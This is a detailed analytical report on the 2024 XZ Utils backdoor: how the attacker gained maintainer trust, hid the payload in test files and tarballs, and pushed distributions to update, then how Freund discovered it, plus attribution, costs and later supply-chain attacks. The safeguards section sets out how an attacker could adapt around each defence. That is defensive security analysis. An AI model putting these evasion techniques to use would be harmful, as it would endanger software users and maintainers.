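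Replacing test files twice in two weeks might have attracted attention, and the attacker prepared for that in 5.6.1. Its scripts searched the test folder for two new pairs of markers and would run any code they found between them. No file in the release contained these markers. Cox and Coldwind both interpret the addition as a way to update the backdoor later by adding new test files, without inventing reasons for changing old ones.

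### The disabled sandbox check

Jia Tan also weakened a defence unrelated to sshd. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up permissions it does not need. The xz command uses it to limit the harm a malicious compressed file can do if it exploits a bug. Before building xz, the build system compiles a small test program to check whether Landlock is available. If the test program fails to compile, the build system leaves out Landlock support.

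A commit described as an improvement to this test put a stray full stop at the start of a line. The test program could no longer compile, so the build always left Landlock out. Cox dates the change to 28 February, but the commit text that Velvindron (2024) reproduced is dated 26 February. Cox also places the error in the configure script, but Collin found it in the instructions for CMake, an alternative build system, and fixed it on 30 March.

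The backdoor's trigger worked only through the configure script, whereas the stray full stop disabled the Landlock protection only in CMake builds. The full stop therefore did nothing to help the attack on sshd. Cox suspects it was groundwork for something else but cannot say what. It could also be a typo, although Collin calls it sabotage.

### Persuading distributions to update

The attacker still needed distributions to adopt the new versions. Jia Tan began emailing Jones about Fedora 40 on 27 February, three days after the first release. Jones told Fedora's developers in early March that 5.6.0 had seemed a safe change and that the team had added it to Fedora 40 at the xz author's request. He later described Jia Tan as "very insistent".

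This kind of insistence was not a warning sign. Jones explained on Fedora's mailing list (2024) that he had encouraged distributions to package or update his own projects, and that packagers normally welcome a keen maintainer.

Debian had taken 5.6.0 two days after its release, before any known public campaign for it. Hans Jansen asked Debian to take 5.6.1 on 25 March, and Debian's changelog records the import two days later. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu, whose next release already had 5.6.0, to copy the 5.6.1 package from Debian. The request, *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, quoted release notes about two ifunc bugs, one serious. Those bugs were real, so an Ubuntu developer who checked the argument would have found it sound.

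### Was the attacker in a hurry?

The backdoor could reach sshd only because libsystemd loaded liblzma. On 29 February, a developer called "teknoraver" proposed that libsystemd load compression libraries only when it needed them. Sshd's start-up notice involves no compression, so sshd would no longer have loaded liblzma. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Each distribution would have closed this route to sshd when it adopted the new version of systemd.

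Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, whom Cox cites, speculated that the attacker knew about this change and sped up the work because of it. This is an inference from the dates, and no statement or document from the attacker supports it.

The proposal came five days after 5.6.0 was released, so it cannot explain the timing of that release. However, teknoraver later said that the change was one of a series, and it was mentioned twice in late January. Someone following systemd closely could have had about a month's warning. The code's quality is also consistent with haste. The first version caused the Valgrind errors, and the second checked five times in a row that it was running on Linux, then once more in a line that was useless because it lacked spaces.

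Other evidence suggests the attack was well under way before those mentions. Collin renamed a source file on 11 January 2024, and the malicious script looked for the file under its new name. Cox infers that the attacker had been working on the code well before the renaming and had to adapt it. Przymus and Durieux suggest a different deadline, the release of Red Hat 9.4 at the end of April. The attacker could have had both deadlines in mind.

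The evidence that the attacker was rushing is stronger for version 5.6.1 than for 5.6.0. By 9 March, systemd had accepted the change, and Fedora developers were investigating errors that traced to the backdoor's entry point.

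## March 2024: how the backdoor was discovered, and how much was luck

The Valgrind errors on Fedora had stopped by the time Debian imported version 5.6.1 on 27 March. Andres Freund found the backdoor that week, on a Debian machine that still had 5.6.0.

### A benchmark with too much noise

Freund works on PostgreSQL, a free database system, and specialises in its performance. He described the discovery on Oxide and Friends (2024), a podcast by the computer company Oxide. A colleague had written a patch to speed up reading from disk, and Freund wanted to make sure it didn't slow down queries whose data was already in memory. He was measuring a slowdown of only 1 to 2 per cent, which other activity on the machine could easily hide. His results varied more than he liked, so he checked which other programs were running.

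Every so often an sshd process appeared and used a surprising amount of processor time. The machine was directly on the internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in with guessed usernames, but sshd should reject those attempts almost immediately. Freund had turned off password logins, so password checking could not explain the processor use either. He saw the processes repeatedly over several hours before he decided to investigate, and he stopped and resumed the investigation a couple of times.

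Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. It attributed much of sshd's time to liblzma, a compression library, but could not identify the function responsible. This made no sense to him, because rejecting a login involves no compression.

After half an hour or so, the problem began to seem familiar to Freund. About a month earlier, following some package updates, Valgrind had reported invalid memory writes in his automated PostgreSQL tests. He was about to travel, did not find the cause, and silenced the warning. His command history from that time helped him remember what he had looked at. The same names from liblzma appeared in the old warning and the new profile.

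Freund noticed how much processor time strangers' failed logins were using, as he explained in a comment on the Linux news site LWN less than three hours after the public announcement (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). He added that he had not noticed anything while logging in, correcting the popular story that he noticed his own login was half a second slow.

### Half a second before sshd's own code began

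The half-second figure comes from Freund's announcement. He timed a login attempt on his own machine with a nonexistent username. It failed both times, as it should, but took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The program making the connection used the same processor time in both tests, so the server accounted for the difference.

The delay came from the payload's search for functions to intercept. Each library in memory has a symbol table, which lists the names of its functions and where to find them. The payload checked these names one at a time, using a disguised method of recognising them that took several processor cycles per character. sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for each connection, so every login attempt repeated the search.

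Freund told the Oxide and Friends podcast that a less disguised search might have taken a few hundred microseconds, which he would never have noticed. The attacker could also have postponed most of the lookups until someone connected with the right key. Based on the style of the code, Freund guesses that skilled people developed the techniques and less experienced colleagues then overused them.

Freund took longer to work out that the delay was malicious than to notice it. The delay occurred before sshd began running its own code, which is rare for a program with such small libraries. The debugger kept losing track of where the program was, so Freund used a feature of Intel processors that records the exact path a program takes, and compared runs with and without the backdoor active. He also found that he could reproduce the delay without a working server, since asking sshd to print its help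 text took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and 0.01 seconds without it.

The split between repository and tarball initially led Freund to suspect that the backdoor came from Debian. He tried to reproduce the problem with his own build, but he used the archive that GitHub generates from the repository, which produced a clean library. Debian's copy of the source contained the malicious text, so he suspected Debian's packager, or someone who had broken into the packager's machine. He was already writing a report to Debian when he realised that the official tarball contained the same text. He then looked up who had added the test files that the text referred to, and found that it was Jia Tan.

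Freund estimated that he needed a couple of hours to be sure something was wrong and a few more days to produce a report. He kept the first day free of meetings. On the second he sat through several, unable to concentrate or tell anyone why.

### The disclosure on 28 and 29 March

Someone who finds a security flaw normally reports it privately to the project. But the contact for XZ Utils was Jia Tan, and Freund thought a report would only prompt the attacker to break into every vulnerable machine they could find. So on 28 March he wrote to Debian's security team, and then to a private mailing list where distributions share unpublished vulnerabilities. One distribution informed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Freund published his findings the next morning, just before a holiday weekend.

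Solar Designer, of the security project Openwall, had suggested the one-day wait as a compromise after some members of the private list asked for immediate publication. The day gave several distributions time to prepare updates, so their users could install a fix as soon as they heard the news. Solar Designer also worried about what the attacker might do after learning how much people knew.

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy would have preferred to discuss everything in the open from the start. He argued that administrators can protect themselves without waiting for an official fix, and that a few hours can matter. Marc Deslauriers, of Ubuntu's publisher Canonical, replied that early publication could let anybody use a backdoor that only one party could use before. Freund shared this fear, which was reasonable on 28 March because researchers took several more days to establish that the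 backdoor worked only for the holder of a private key. Ormandy's position looks stronger in light of that finding, because the wait kept no copycats out and left the attacker's access open for another day, although the updates prepared in that time were a benefit.

The secrecy did not fully hold for even a day. Richard Jones, quoted by the security company Xygeni, wrote that someone had inadvertently broken it and that Fedora's developers had raced overnight to fix their packages.

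The repair was simple because distributions only had to return to an older version of XZ Utils. Update programs normally don't replace a package with a lower-numbered one, so Debian numbered its replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1".

### Which systems had the code

The compromised versions had reached testers and people who like to run the newest software, but not the editions that cautious administrators use. Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, reported that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected. Red Hat (2024) gave the same assurance for its commercial system, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, gave it for SUSE's commercial system. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, compiled a list of affected systems, and the news site OMG! Ubuntu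 described the situation on Ubuntu.

| System | When it had a compromised version | Did the backdoor work? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 26 February to 28 March | Yes | *Timeline of the xz open source attack* |
| Debian testing | From 5 March | Yes | *Timeline of the xz open source attack* |
| Fedora Rawhide (development edition) | Late February to late March | Yes, except while ifunc was off | Jones, Red Hat |
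| Fedora 40 beta | Two early builds of 5.6.0 | Unclear | Red Hat |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March | Yes | Meissner |
| Kali Linux | 26 to 29 March | Probably | CIRCL |
| Ubuntu 24.04, before release | Only in an optional area for proposed updates | Probably | OMG! Ubuntu |
| Arch Linux, Homebrew, pkgsrc | Arch until 28 March | No, as they build neither Debian nor RPM packages | CNCF |

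The sources conflict on whether the backdoor worked in Fedora 40. Red Hat believed the malicious code had not taken effect there, but the two builds it named are both on Jones's earlier list of versions with the memory errors that the backdoor caused. Some beta testers may therefore have had a working backdoor before Jones turned ifunc off.

Nobody has reported seeing the attacker use the backdoor, but it could suppress or falsify log entries, so clean logs are weak evidence that it went unused. Meissner advised openSUSE users to reinstall any machine whose SSH service was reachable from the internet, because they probably could not detect a break-in on the machine itself. Red Hat told people to stop using Rawhide at once.

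The distributions also had to worry about the computers that build their packages. Debian halted its builds on 30 March to reinstall its build machines from the stable edition. According to Canonical's *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024), the company deleted and rebuilt every package it had built for Ubuntu 24.04 since 26 February. This delayed the beta by a week, to 11 April.

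### Copies left over in 2025

Some copies of the backdoor remained after the clean-up. Many companies run software in containers, isolated environments that start from a stored image of a small operating system. Developers often take an image from Docker Hub, a public collection, and add their own program to it. An image keeps the libraries it was built with until someone rebuilds it.

Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor. The security company had come across them while testing its detection tools on nearly 15 terabytes of images. It then searched for images built on those 12, which brought the total to more than 35. Four of the derived images were their publishers' latest versions.

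The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index of which images depend on which, so Binarly checked a list of likely candidates compiled by hand. It looked only at Debian images and did not search for images built on the derived ones.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images. They declined because the images were outdated, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly agreed that people should use current images but still considered leaving these up a significant risk. The practical danger is small because an attacker would need the private key and a network connection to a container running sshd, which most containers don't run. The images matter more as evidence of how far a backdoor can spread in a month and how hard it is to find every copy afterwards.

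### The case for luck

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security (2024) that the cybersecurity world "got really lucky", and that the backdoor was discovered weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have adopted the code. That estimate is about right for Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04, which were both due in April. Debian had more time, as its next stable release did not come out until August 2025.

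Freund himself, posting on the social network Mastodon as AndresFreundTec, said the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". He gave Oxide and Friends several examples:

- In other years he had spent this part of PostgreSQL's release cycle finishing his own code, and might not have been measuring performance at all.
- His test server had fairly slow processor cores, and he had switched off the feature that temporarily speeds them up. On his laptop the delay would have been much shorter.
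- Had he allowed password logins, he could have put the processor time down to the checking of passwords.
- He doubts that he would have solved the problem without the earlier Valgrind warning.
- He is also unsure that he would have solved it if Debian had already adopted 5.6.1, which removed revealing function names.

The last of these was very close, since Debian adopted 5.6.1 only the day before Freund's report.

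These coincidences explain why Freund found the backdoor in March, but someone else might still have found it in May. If the backdoor had reached stable editions, many more administrators would have had servers that wasted half a second of processor time on every login attempt. Freund is unsure how long it would have stayed hidden. He said people ignore a lot of unexplained processor use but are more alert to oddities in SSH, and he did not think discovery would have taken years.

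### The warnings that others saw

The opposing view is that someone was bound to find the backdoor because so many people test new Linux software. The symptoms appeared quickly, which supports this view, so the important question is what people did about them.

Gentoo's crashes are weak evidence, because anyone who had traced them to their source would have found an ordinary bug. The same is true of a build failure that James (2024) worked around for Gentoo in *app-arch/xz-utils* on 4 March.

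The Valgrind errors are a much better test, because the backdoor did cause them. Jones reproduced them but told Fedora's developers that he was still not sure what was going on, and asked for a fuller trace of the function calls involved. Nobody added one to the bug report. On 5 March Scott, who had reported the errors, confirmed that the tests were passing again with ifunc off, which removed the pressure to explain them.

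Freund had done much the same with his own warning. When he reread it after the discovery, he thought it contained enough to reveal the problem. At least two groups of testers, working on unrelated programs, had encountered the backdoor's side effects within weeks of its release, and both had found a way to make the errors stop. That was a sensible response to what looked like a bug in someone else's library, since most strange errors are bugs and nobody can trace them all.

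There is strong reason to doubt that discovery was inevitable. More testers meant more reports of symptoms, but the reports went to Jia Tan, who could make the symptoms disappear, as with the Valgrind errors. A complaint about slow logins would probably have gone to Jia Tan too. Freund pointed out that a later version could have cut the login delay to a few milliseconds. In that case, he thought, people would most likely have found the backdoor by investigating a break-in that used it.

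It therefore seems likely that someone would have found the backdoor within a year or so if the attacker had left the code as it was, but much less likely if the attacker had kept improving it. It was mostly luck that someone found it before it reached stable Linux releases.

### What did not depend on luck

Freund had the chance to find the backdoor because Debian releases software in stages. He was running version 5.6.0 within weeks of its publication, on a server that strangers were trying to log in to. Debian's stable edition still had an older version.

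Public source code let Freund go from suspicion to proof within days. He could compare Debian's source with the project's, see who had added each file and rebuild the library himself, all without asking permission. An outsider could not do the same with a private AI training run. But public code had not led readers to the backdoor, and Freund thinks the attacker could have put even the trigger in the public repository without anyone noticing.

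Freund's tools and working conditions also mattered. He had used profilers for years, though he describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. His employer, Microsoft, paid him to work on open-source software, and he had a day without meetings to investigate something unrelated to his task.

Even the Valgrind errors came partly from people's interest in profiling. As Freund understands it, the payload assumed that programs had been compiled without frame pointers, which are markers in memory that help a profiler work out which function called which. Freund compiled his own tests with frame pointers, and Fedora had recently made them its default. When they were present, the payload wrote to the wrong place.

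The attacker's code was elaborate partly because it had to get around existing defences, such as the read-only table of function locations. Freund had been sceptical of protections like this, which slow programs down and don't stop a determined attacker. He told Oxide and Friends that he now values them more, because getting around them creates noise that someone may notice.

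## Who was responsible, and how common such attacks are

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind Jia Tan. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi 2026, last updated in July), a book about the case, argues that nobody may ever identify them. The companies that ran Jia Tan's email and code hosting probably have connection records, but they have not published any. Outsiders have had to work from names, a network address and the times of several hundred commits.

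### Names and addresses

The name "Jia Tan" is probably invented. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records a single commit signed "Jia Cheong Tan". "Jia" is the standard mainland Chinese spelling, while "Cheong" and "Tan" are common spellings in Singapore and Malaysia, where many names mix the two spelling systems. The name could belong to a Singaporean or have been chosen by someone who wanted to appear Singaporean.

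On the day Freund announced the backdoor, Jia Tan was connected to the project's chat channel from an address in Singapore. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* traced the address to a VPN, a service that passes its customers' traffic through its own servers, so Jia Tan could have been anywhere.

Some of the accounts that supported Jia Tan used Proton Mail, which creates an encryption key for each address. The Intercept found that these keys were created on the day of the user's first message to the mailing list or a few days before. This suggests that someone made the accounts to support Jia Tan, though users can replace the key on an old account. The Intercept also cites a leaked document from HBGary Federal, an American defence contractor, on how to build an elaborate online history for a false identity. The XZ accounts had no such history, so whoever ran them either did not work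 to that standard or thought a quiet mailing list did not require it.

### Time zones and working hours

Each commit records a time and the time zone set on the author's computer. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) counted 690 commits under Jia Tan's name. Of these, 676 used the zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which covers China, Singapore and the Philippines. The other 14 were two hours ahead in winter and three in summer, as in Israel and much of eastern Europe. Colomar, a developer, suggested that Jia Tan lived in China, worked for Israel and sometimes travelled there.

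Hess (2024) replied the same day that Collin had committed many of those 14 changes, so they probably showed Collin's time zone. Collin lives in Finland, which uses both offsets. Colomar had also found four commits from early 2024 that Jia Tan seemed to have made in a time zone two hours ahead of Greenwich. These were Collin's changes, which Jia Tan had reapplied with their original dates. Colomar withdrew the finding after two days and concluded that everything Jia Tan did was in the Chinese time zone. By then, as Bachmeyer remarked, the press had given the mistaken version a good deal of coverage.

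Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger had used the odd timestamps to argue that Jia Tan was really in eastern Europe or western Russia. They also noticed that Jia Tan tended not to work on eastern European holidays. The correction does not affect that observation, but a few days without work in two years are weak evidence.

Bachmeyer (2024) ignored the stated time zones and looked at when the commits happened. About 85 per cent fell between noon and 5 pm Greenwich time, or 91 per cent excluding the busy months of 2024. These times are better evidence than the stated zones, because faking a working day for two years is much harder than changing a computer's time zone. But they fit several places. In China those hours run from 8 pm to 1 am, which would suit someone with a day job. In eastern Europe they are the afternoon and early evening, and Bachmeyer thought the sharp drop at the end looked like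 the close of an office day.

Jia Tan may have chosen these hours to get quick answers from Collin, since they were also the afternoon and early evening in Finland. Bachmeyer considers the pattern a weak indicator on its own. It is still some evidence against Israel being responsible, because Jia Tan often worked on Friday nights and mostly took Sundays off.

### An unproven claim of responsibility

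One person has reportedly claimed to have led the attack. *Chinese Government official's son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies* (King, 2024), published by the Australian news outlet The Nightly, describes chat messages he sent about 48 hours after Freund's announcement. The article does not name him, but describes him as the son of a senior Chinese official and a member of a government-sponsored hacking group. He said that one accomplice had written the backdoor and another had run the GitHub account. He also said he had "poisoned" a second open-source project, which he did not name.

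The messages are weak evidence. All the technical details in those King quotes were already public, and people in hacking groups have reason to boast to each other. No government or security company appears to have confirmed the story.

Signing a message with the backdoor's private key would have been an easy way to give strong proof. There is no sign that the man in the chat offered to do this. That doesn't rule out his involvement, since he said someone else wrote the code, but it means the only evidence for his claim is his word.

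### A state agency, a small group or one person

The case for a state agency rests mainly on motive. The operation ran for 29 months without bringing in any money, and the backdoor would have given whoever held its key covert access to a great many servers. Such access is worth more to a spy than to a thief, who usually wants to be paid sooner. The security researcher The Grugq suspected the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had compromised the network-management software SolarWinds Orion in 2019 and 2020. But the two operations are similar only in general ways, and other countries' agencies also attack software suppliers.

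Criminals could have had a motive too, because they can sell access to servers. The operation was also uneven for a well-funded agency. Securelist calls it patient and planned in advance, but "somewhat clumsily executed".

Jonathan Corbet, a journalist who covers Linux, thought that work on so many fronts suggested more than one person. The attacker had to maintain a library, invent correspondents, write a difficult payload and lobby distributions. Freund guessed that skilled people designed the techniques and less experienced ones applied them, which also suggests a team. However, most of these tasks came one after another, and some were small. The known pressure on Collin in 2022, for example, was eight short emails. One very capable programmer could have done all of it. In 2024, Molly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation would not rule out a lone developer.

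A small team working for a state, directly or as a contractor, was most likely responsible, because that best explains the attacker's patience and range of skills. The evidence is not good enough to identify the country.

### What the operation cost

The cost of the attack can only be estimated roughly. Counts of Jia Tan's commits range from 276 to 690, partly because the higher figure includes copies of the same change on different branches of the code. If each commit took three hours on average, including tests, reviews and correspondence, the useful work took about 800 to 2,100 hours, or roughly half a working year to a little over one. The backdoor might have taken another six months to two years of skilled work. The total would then be one to three person-years, or $200,000 to $600,000 if a year of such work costs $200,000.

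The three hours and the time for the backdoor are guesses, so the true figure could easily be half or double this. A reader commenting on *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024), an LWN article, imagined one "star" programmer and a few colleagues working part-time for several years. That would put the figure near the top of this range or above it.

Any prediction depends on the cost of an attempt, which determines who can afford to try and how often. Suppose an attempt costs $400,000 and one in four succeeds. Each success then costs an average of $1.6 million, which is little for an intelligence agency that wants access to servers around the world but a lot for a criminal group that could buy a stolen password instead.

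Besides costing money, a long operation risks losing its target through other people's routine maintenance. The systemd change, for example, would soon have closed this operation's route to sshd. However, much of the labour went into ordinary patches, which AI models can now write cheaply, so a similar operation would probably cost less today.

### Other attempts to take over projects

On 15 April 2024, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warned that the XZ case might not be isolated. OpenJS had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders wanted it to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, but gave no details of any. They also wanted to become maintainers, despite having done little work on the project. The two foundations reported a similar pattern at two other JavaScript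 projects that OpenJS did not host.

None of the people who wrote to OpenJS received privileged access. The foundation alerted CISA and the leaders of the other two projects. The warning did not name the projects or the senders, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were attacks or clumsy offers of help.

The emails resemble the pressure on Collin in 2022, but the OpenJS senders had no one like Jia Tan, whose patches made promotion to maintainer look reasonable. If these were attacks, they took little effort, and a maintainer could refuse the requests without losing a useful colleague.

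An attempt that takes little effort can still work. In 2018 Dominic Tarr gave control of event-stream, a small JavaScript package he no longer used, to a stranger who had emailed him offering to maintain it. The stranger made some harmless changes, then added code to steal bitcoin from users of one particular wallet. This took months at most, because Tarr was glad to hand the package over.

Bachmeyer doubts that Jia Tan's group attacked any other package, because so much of the work was specific to getting from liblzma into sshd. That is a reasonable inference from the code, but the group's way of gaining a maintainer's trust would work on almost any small project.

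### Quick attacks in 2025 and 2026

Many recent attackers have stolen someone else's access instead of building trust themselves. LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to different AI models, suffered two such attacks in 2026. In March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes a suspected takeover of a maintainer's account, possibly with credentials from an earlier breach of Trivy, a security scanner. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*.

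The October attack began with a mistake. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key. The company noticed and removed the file, but never cancelled the key.
- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub token, a string of characters that works like a password. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers.
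- On 21 October, the attacker redirected the release system to a lookalike repository and published a malicious version at about 11:40.
- A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23.

An account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office normally had to approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own release system had built and signed the malicious version.

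This attacker took 11 days from first access to release, and the published timeline shows activity on only two of those days. Jia Tan took 28 months from the first patch to the backdoored release, but that release lasted 34 days, compared with less than two hours for LiteLLM's on PyPI.

Two hours was enough for the malicious LiteLLM version to steal credentials from the machines that installed it and leave a backdoor on them. The stolen credentials remained useful until their owners changed them. A tampered copy of an add-on for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had a similar effect that month. Markovic (2026), in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, reports that it opened developers' machines to remote logins and sent their data to the attacker.

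States also attack open-source software repeatedly. In July 2026 Amazon linked one North Korean group to four compromises since 2025 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software*). An operator who spent more than two years on each target would have to run several false identities at once to match that rate.

These cases suggest that patience isn't worthwhile for attackers who want credentials or money quickly. They are much weaker evidence about attackers who want lasting, secret access. A malicious release that someone catches within hours will never reach Debian's stable edition. Jia Tan needed a backdoor that would go undetected for the months it takes to get there, and being the maintainer made that easier.

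Attackers may also be able to stay hidden with less effort. In 2026 attackers repeatedly tampered with AOMEI Backupper, a backup program for Windows. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) reports tampering observed on 28 May and 16 July. Each time the attackers restored the authentic files soon afterwards, so someone who checked the download a day later would have found nothing wrong. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) describes several such short windows. The two known dates are seven weeks apart, which is longer than the XZ backdoor lasted.

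### The selection problem

Counts of public incidents overrepresent quick attacks relative to patient ones, and nobody knows by how much. An attacker who steals an account tends to publish a sudden, strange release, which security companies now look for automatically. A patient insider publishes ordinary releases for years, and a successful one would still be doing so undetected.

Even the rate of discovered cases is very uncertain. If discoveries happen at random but at a steady average rate, seeing exactly one gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number of discoveries over the same period. The estimated total number of operations also depends on the share that people discover. One discovery would imply about two operations if people find half of them, and about twenty if they find one in twenty.

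The XZ backdoor was discovered mostly by luck, which gives some reason to think that the share of such attacks that are discovered is low. In the LWN discussion where andresfreund described the discovery, another reader thought it would be hubris to assume that this was the first or only attempt. Making code public doesn't guarantee detection either. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* that spies controlled malicious software from public GitHub repositories for two years, with targets in 23 countries.

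Some evidence suggests that patient insiders are uncommon in small projects. Many people searched for similar backdoors after March 2024, and Nealon's comparison of newcomers found no second infiltrator. If such insiders were common, these searches should have had a fair chance of finding another. But Nealon's method would have missed an infiltrator who was still waiting for permission to merge changes alone. It would also have missed anyone who gave up before doing harm, because their record would look like that of a volunteer who lost interest.

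## Which safeguards would have stopped the attack

Several safeguards would have stopped the backdoor as Jia Tan released it, but the attacker could have got around most of them with more work or more risk. The surest safeguard would have been to keep sshd from loading liblzma, because this backdoor could then not have reached sshd even if nobody had noticed it.

Lins and colleagues divide the attack into five steps: building trust, preparing the project, injecting the backdoor, deploying it to distributions and exploiting it. Preparation included the ifunc patches and the changes at Google's fuzzing service.

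| Safeguard | Step it acts on | Effect on this attack | How the attacker could have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | Deployment | None | No change needed |
| Required second reviewer | Preparation, injection | Probably small | Supply a sock puppet as reviewer |
| Building from the repository | Deployment | Would have stopped both releases | Put the trigger in the repository |
| Reproducible builds | Deployment | None if every builder used the bad tarball | No change needed |
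| No opaque test files | Injection | Would have kept out the two files | Hide the payload in other data |
| Fewer dependencies | Exploitation | Would have cut the route to sshd | Choose another library or target |
| Paid or shared maintenance | Building trust | Might have prevented the takeover | Apply for the paid post |

### Why a valid signature did not help

As a maintainer, Jia Tan had the right to publish releases and signed the backdoored tarballs with the proper key. The signatures were valid, but a valid signature does not show that the contents are safe.

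Lins and colleagues also propose transparency logs, which are public lists of releases that nobody can edit unnoticed. If a thief signs a release with a stolen key, the key's owner can see an entry they did not make. A log would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the entry would have correctly recorded a release that Jia Tan had made and Collin already knew about.

The same limit applies to attestations, which are signed statements that a developer followed certain steps. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 discussion of software supply chains between researchers and 12 participants from six US government agencies, without naming the speakers. Participants compared attested software to food from a clean kitchen, which can still be dangerous.

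### A second reviewer

GitHub lets a project block changes until a set number of people have approved them. This rule would have stopped Jia Tan from merging pull requests alone. But the other reviewer would almost certainly have been Collin, who trusted Jia Tan.

Someone other than Jia Tan did approve two of the preparatory changes. According to Lins and colleagues, Collin approved the change that made Jia Tan the contact for Google's fuzzing service. When Jia Tan later asked Google to stop testing ifunc, an automated check labelled the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a record of contributions, and Google quickly accepted it. A Google engineer explained afterwards that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests. Both approvals relied on Jia Tan's standing in the project, which was genuine by then.

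A reviewer of the malicious commits would have seen only plausible test files and an ignore-list entry, not the trigger. Jia Tan could also have turned off a rule requiring review, if Przymus and Durieux are right that Jia Tan owned the project's GitHub organisation.

A second person would have been more useful at the release stage. If two maintainers had built the tarball separately and published it only when the results matched, Jia Tan could not have added an altered file alone. The attacker would then have needed to control both maintainers or put the trigger in the repository.

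Having more potential reviewers may protect larger projects less than expected. One participant at the government summit said that nobody is really reviewing open-source code, even though a project with 100 maintainers has 99 people who could check each change.

### The gap between the repository and the tarball

Building from the repository would have stopped the attack in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, because the repository lacked the trigger. Few packagers worked this way. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server programs depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the code host generates from the repository, and the origin of nine others was unclear. The rest relied on separately prepared tarballs or other channels. Some projects have no public repository. The maintainer of Postfix, a widely used mail server, refuses to share code before releasing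 it.

Debian's developers disagreed about how much it would have helped to build from the git repository instead of release tarballs. In the mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would have put the trigger in the repository too. Another developer replied that more people now build and test from the repository, which is why the tarballs should match it. That reply is weaker for this backdoor, because the script inserted it only during package builds, so most of those people would have built a clean library.

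Putting the trigger in the repository would still have carried some risk. Developers expect commits to be small and explained, and commits stay on the public record. The attacker deliberately kept the trigger out, which suggests they thought someone might notice it there.

Packagers could also keep using tarballs but compare them with the repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* warns that the differences usually include many generated files and copies of other projects' code, which makes checking them by hand hard and tedious. If anyone could regenerate the tarball exactly from the repository, a computer could do the comparison. Jia Tan's altered file would then have caused a mismatch. Lins and colleagues want code hosts to encourage projects to create tarballs with public, automated scripts, rather than having a maintainer prepare them on a private machine.

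Reproducible builds detect tampering during compilation, but the XZ backdoor was inserted earlier. Independent people compile the same source code and check whether they get identical programs. If they do, nobody tampered with the program at that stage, unless, as *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out, they all used the same compromised compiler. Because the XZ tarball was already malicious, any number of honest builders could have followed Debian's process and produced the same backdoored library.

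In *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), Malka proposes that a distribution rebuild a suspect package from an independently obtained tarball and check that the result is identical to the first build. This would have exposed the payload on Debian or Fedora. On NixOS, both builds would probably have been clean, because the payload was added only when building Debian or RPM packages, which NixOS doesn't produce. The check would also have failed if the attacker had put the trigger in the repository, since both sources would then have contained it.

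### Opaque files and automatic checks

Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate their test files and run them when testing begins, so that the repository contains no unreadable files. Jia Tan would have had trouble complying, because recreating the March 2024 replacement files from their supposed starting value would have produced different files. But many of XZ Utils' older test files were made by hand, so the project would have had to recreate them or allow exceptions, which an attacker could use.

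Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, keep the test files but restrict when a build may read them. Their prototype, Foreman, runs each stage of a build, records which files the stage opens and checks them against a list of permissions. They ran it on the compromised XZ Utils with a rule that the compile stage must not open test files. Foreman gave two warnings, which named exactly the two files that carried the attack.

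That result is impressive for 177 lines of Python, but Pappas and Gazzillo wrote the rule by hand, knowing how the attack worked. They could not also apply it to the configure stage, because that stage legitimately reads test files and would have caused dozens of false alarms. An attacker who knew this could unpack the payload during the configure stage and save it somewhere the compile stage is allowed to read.

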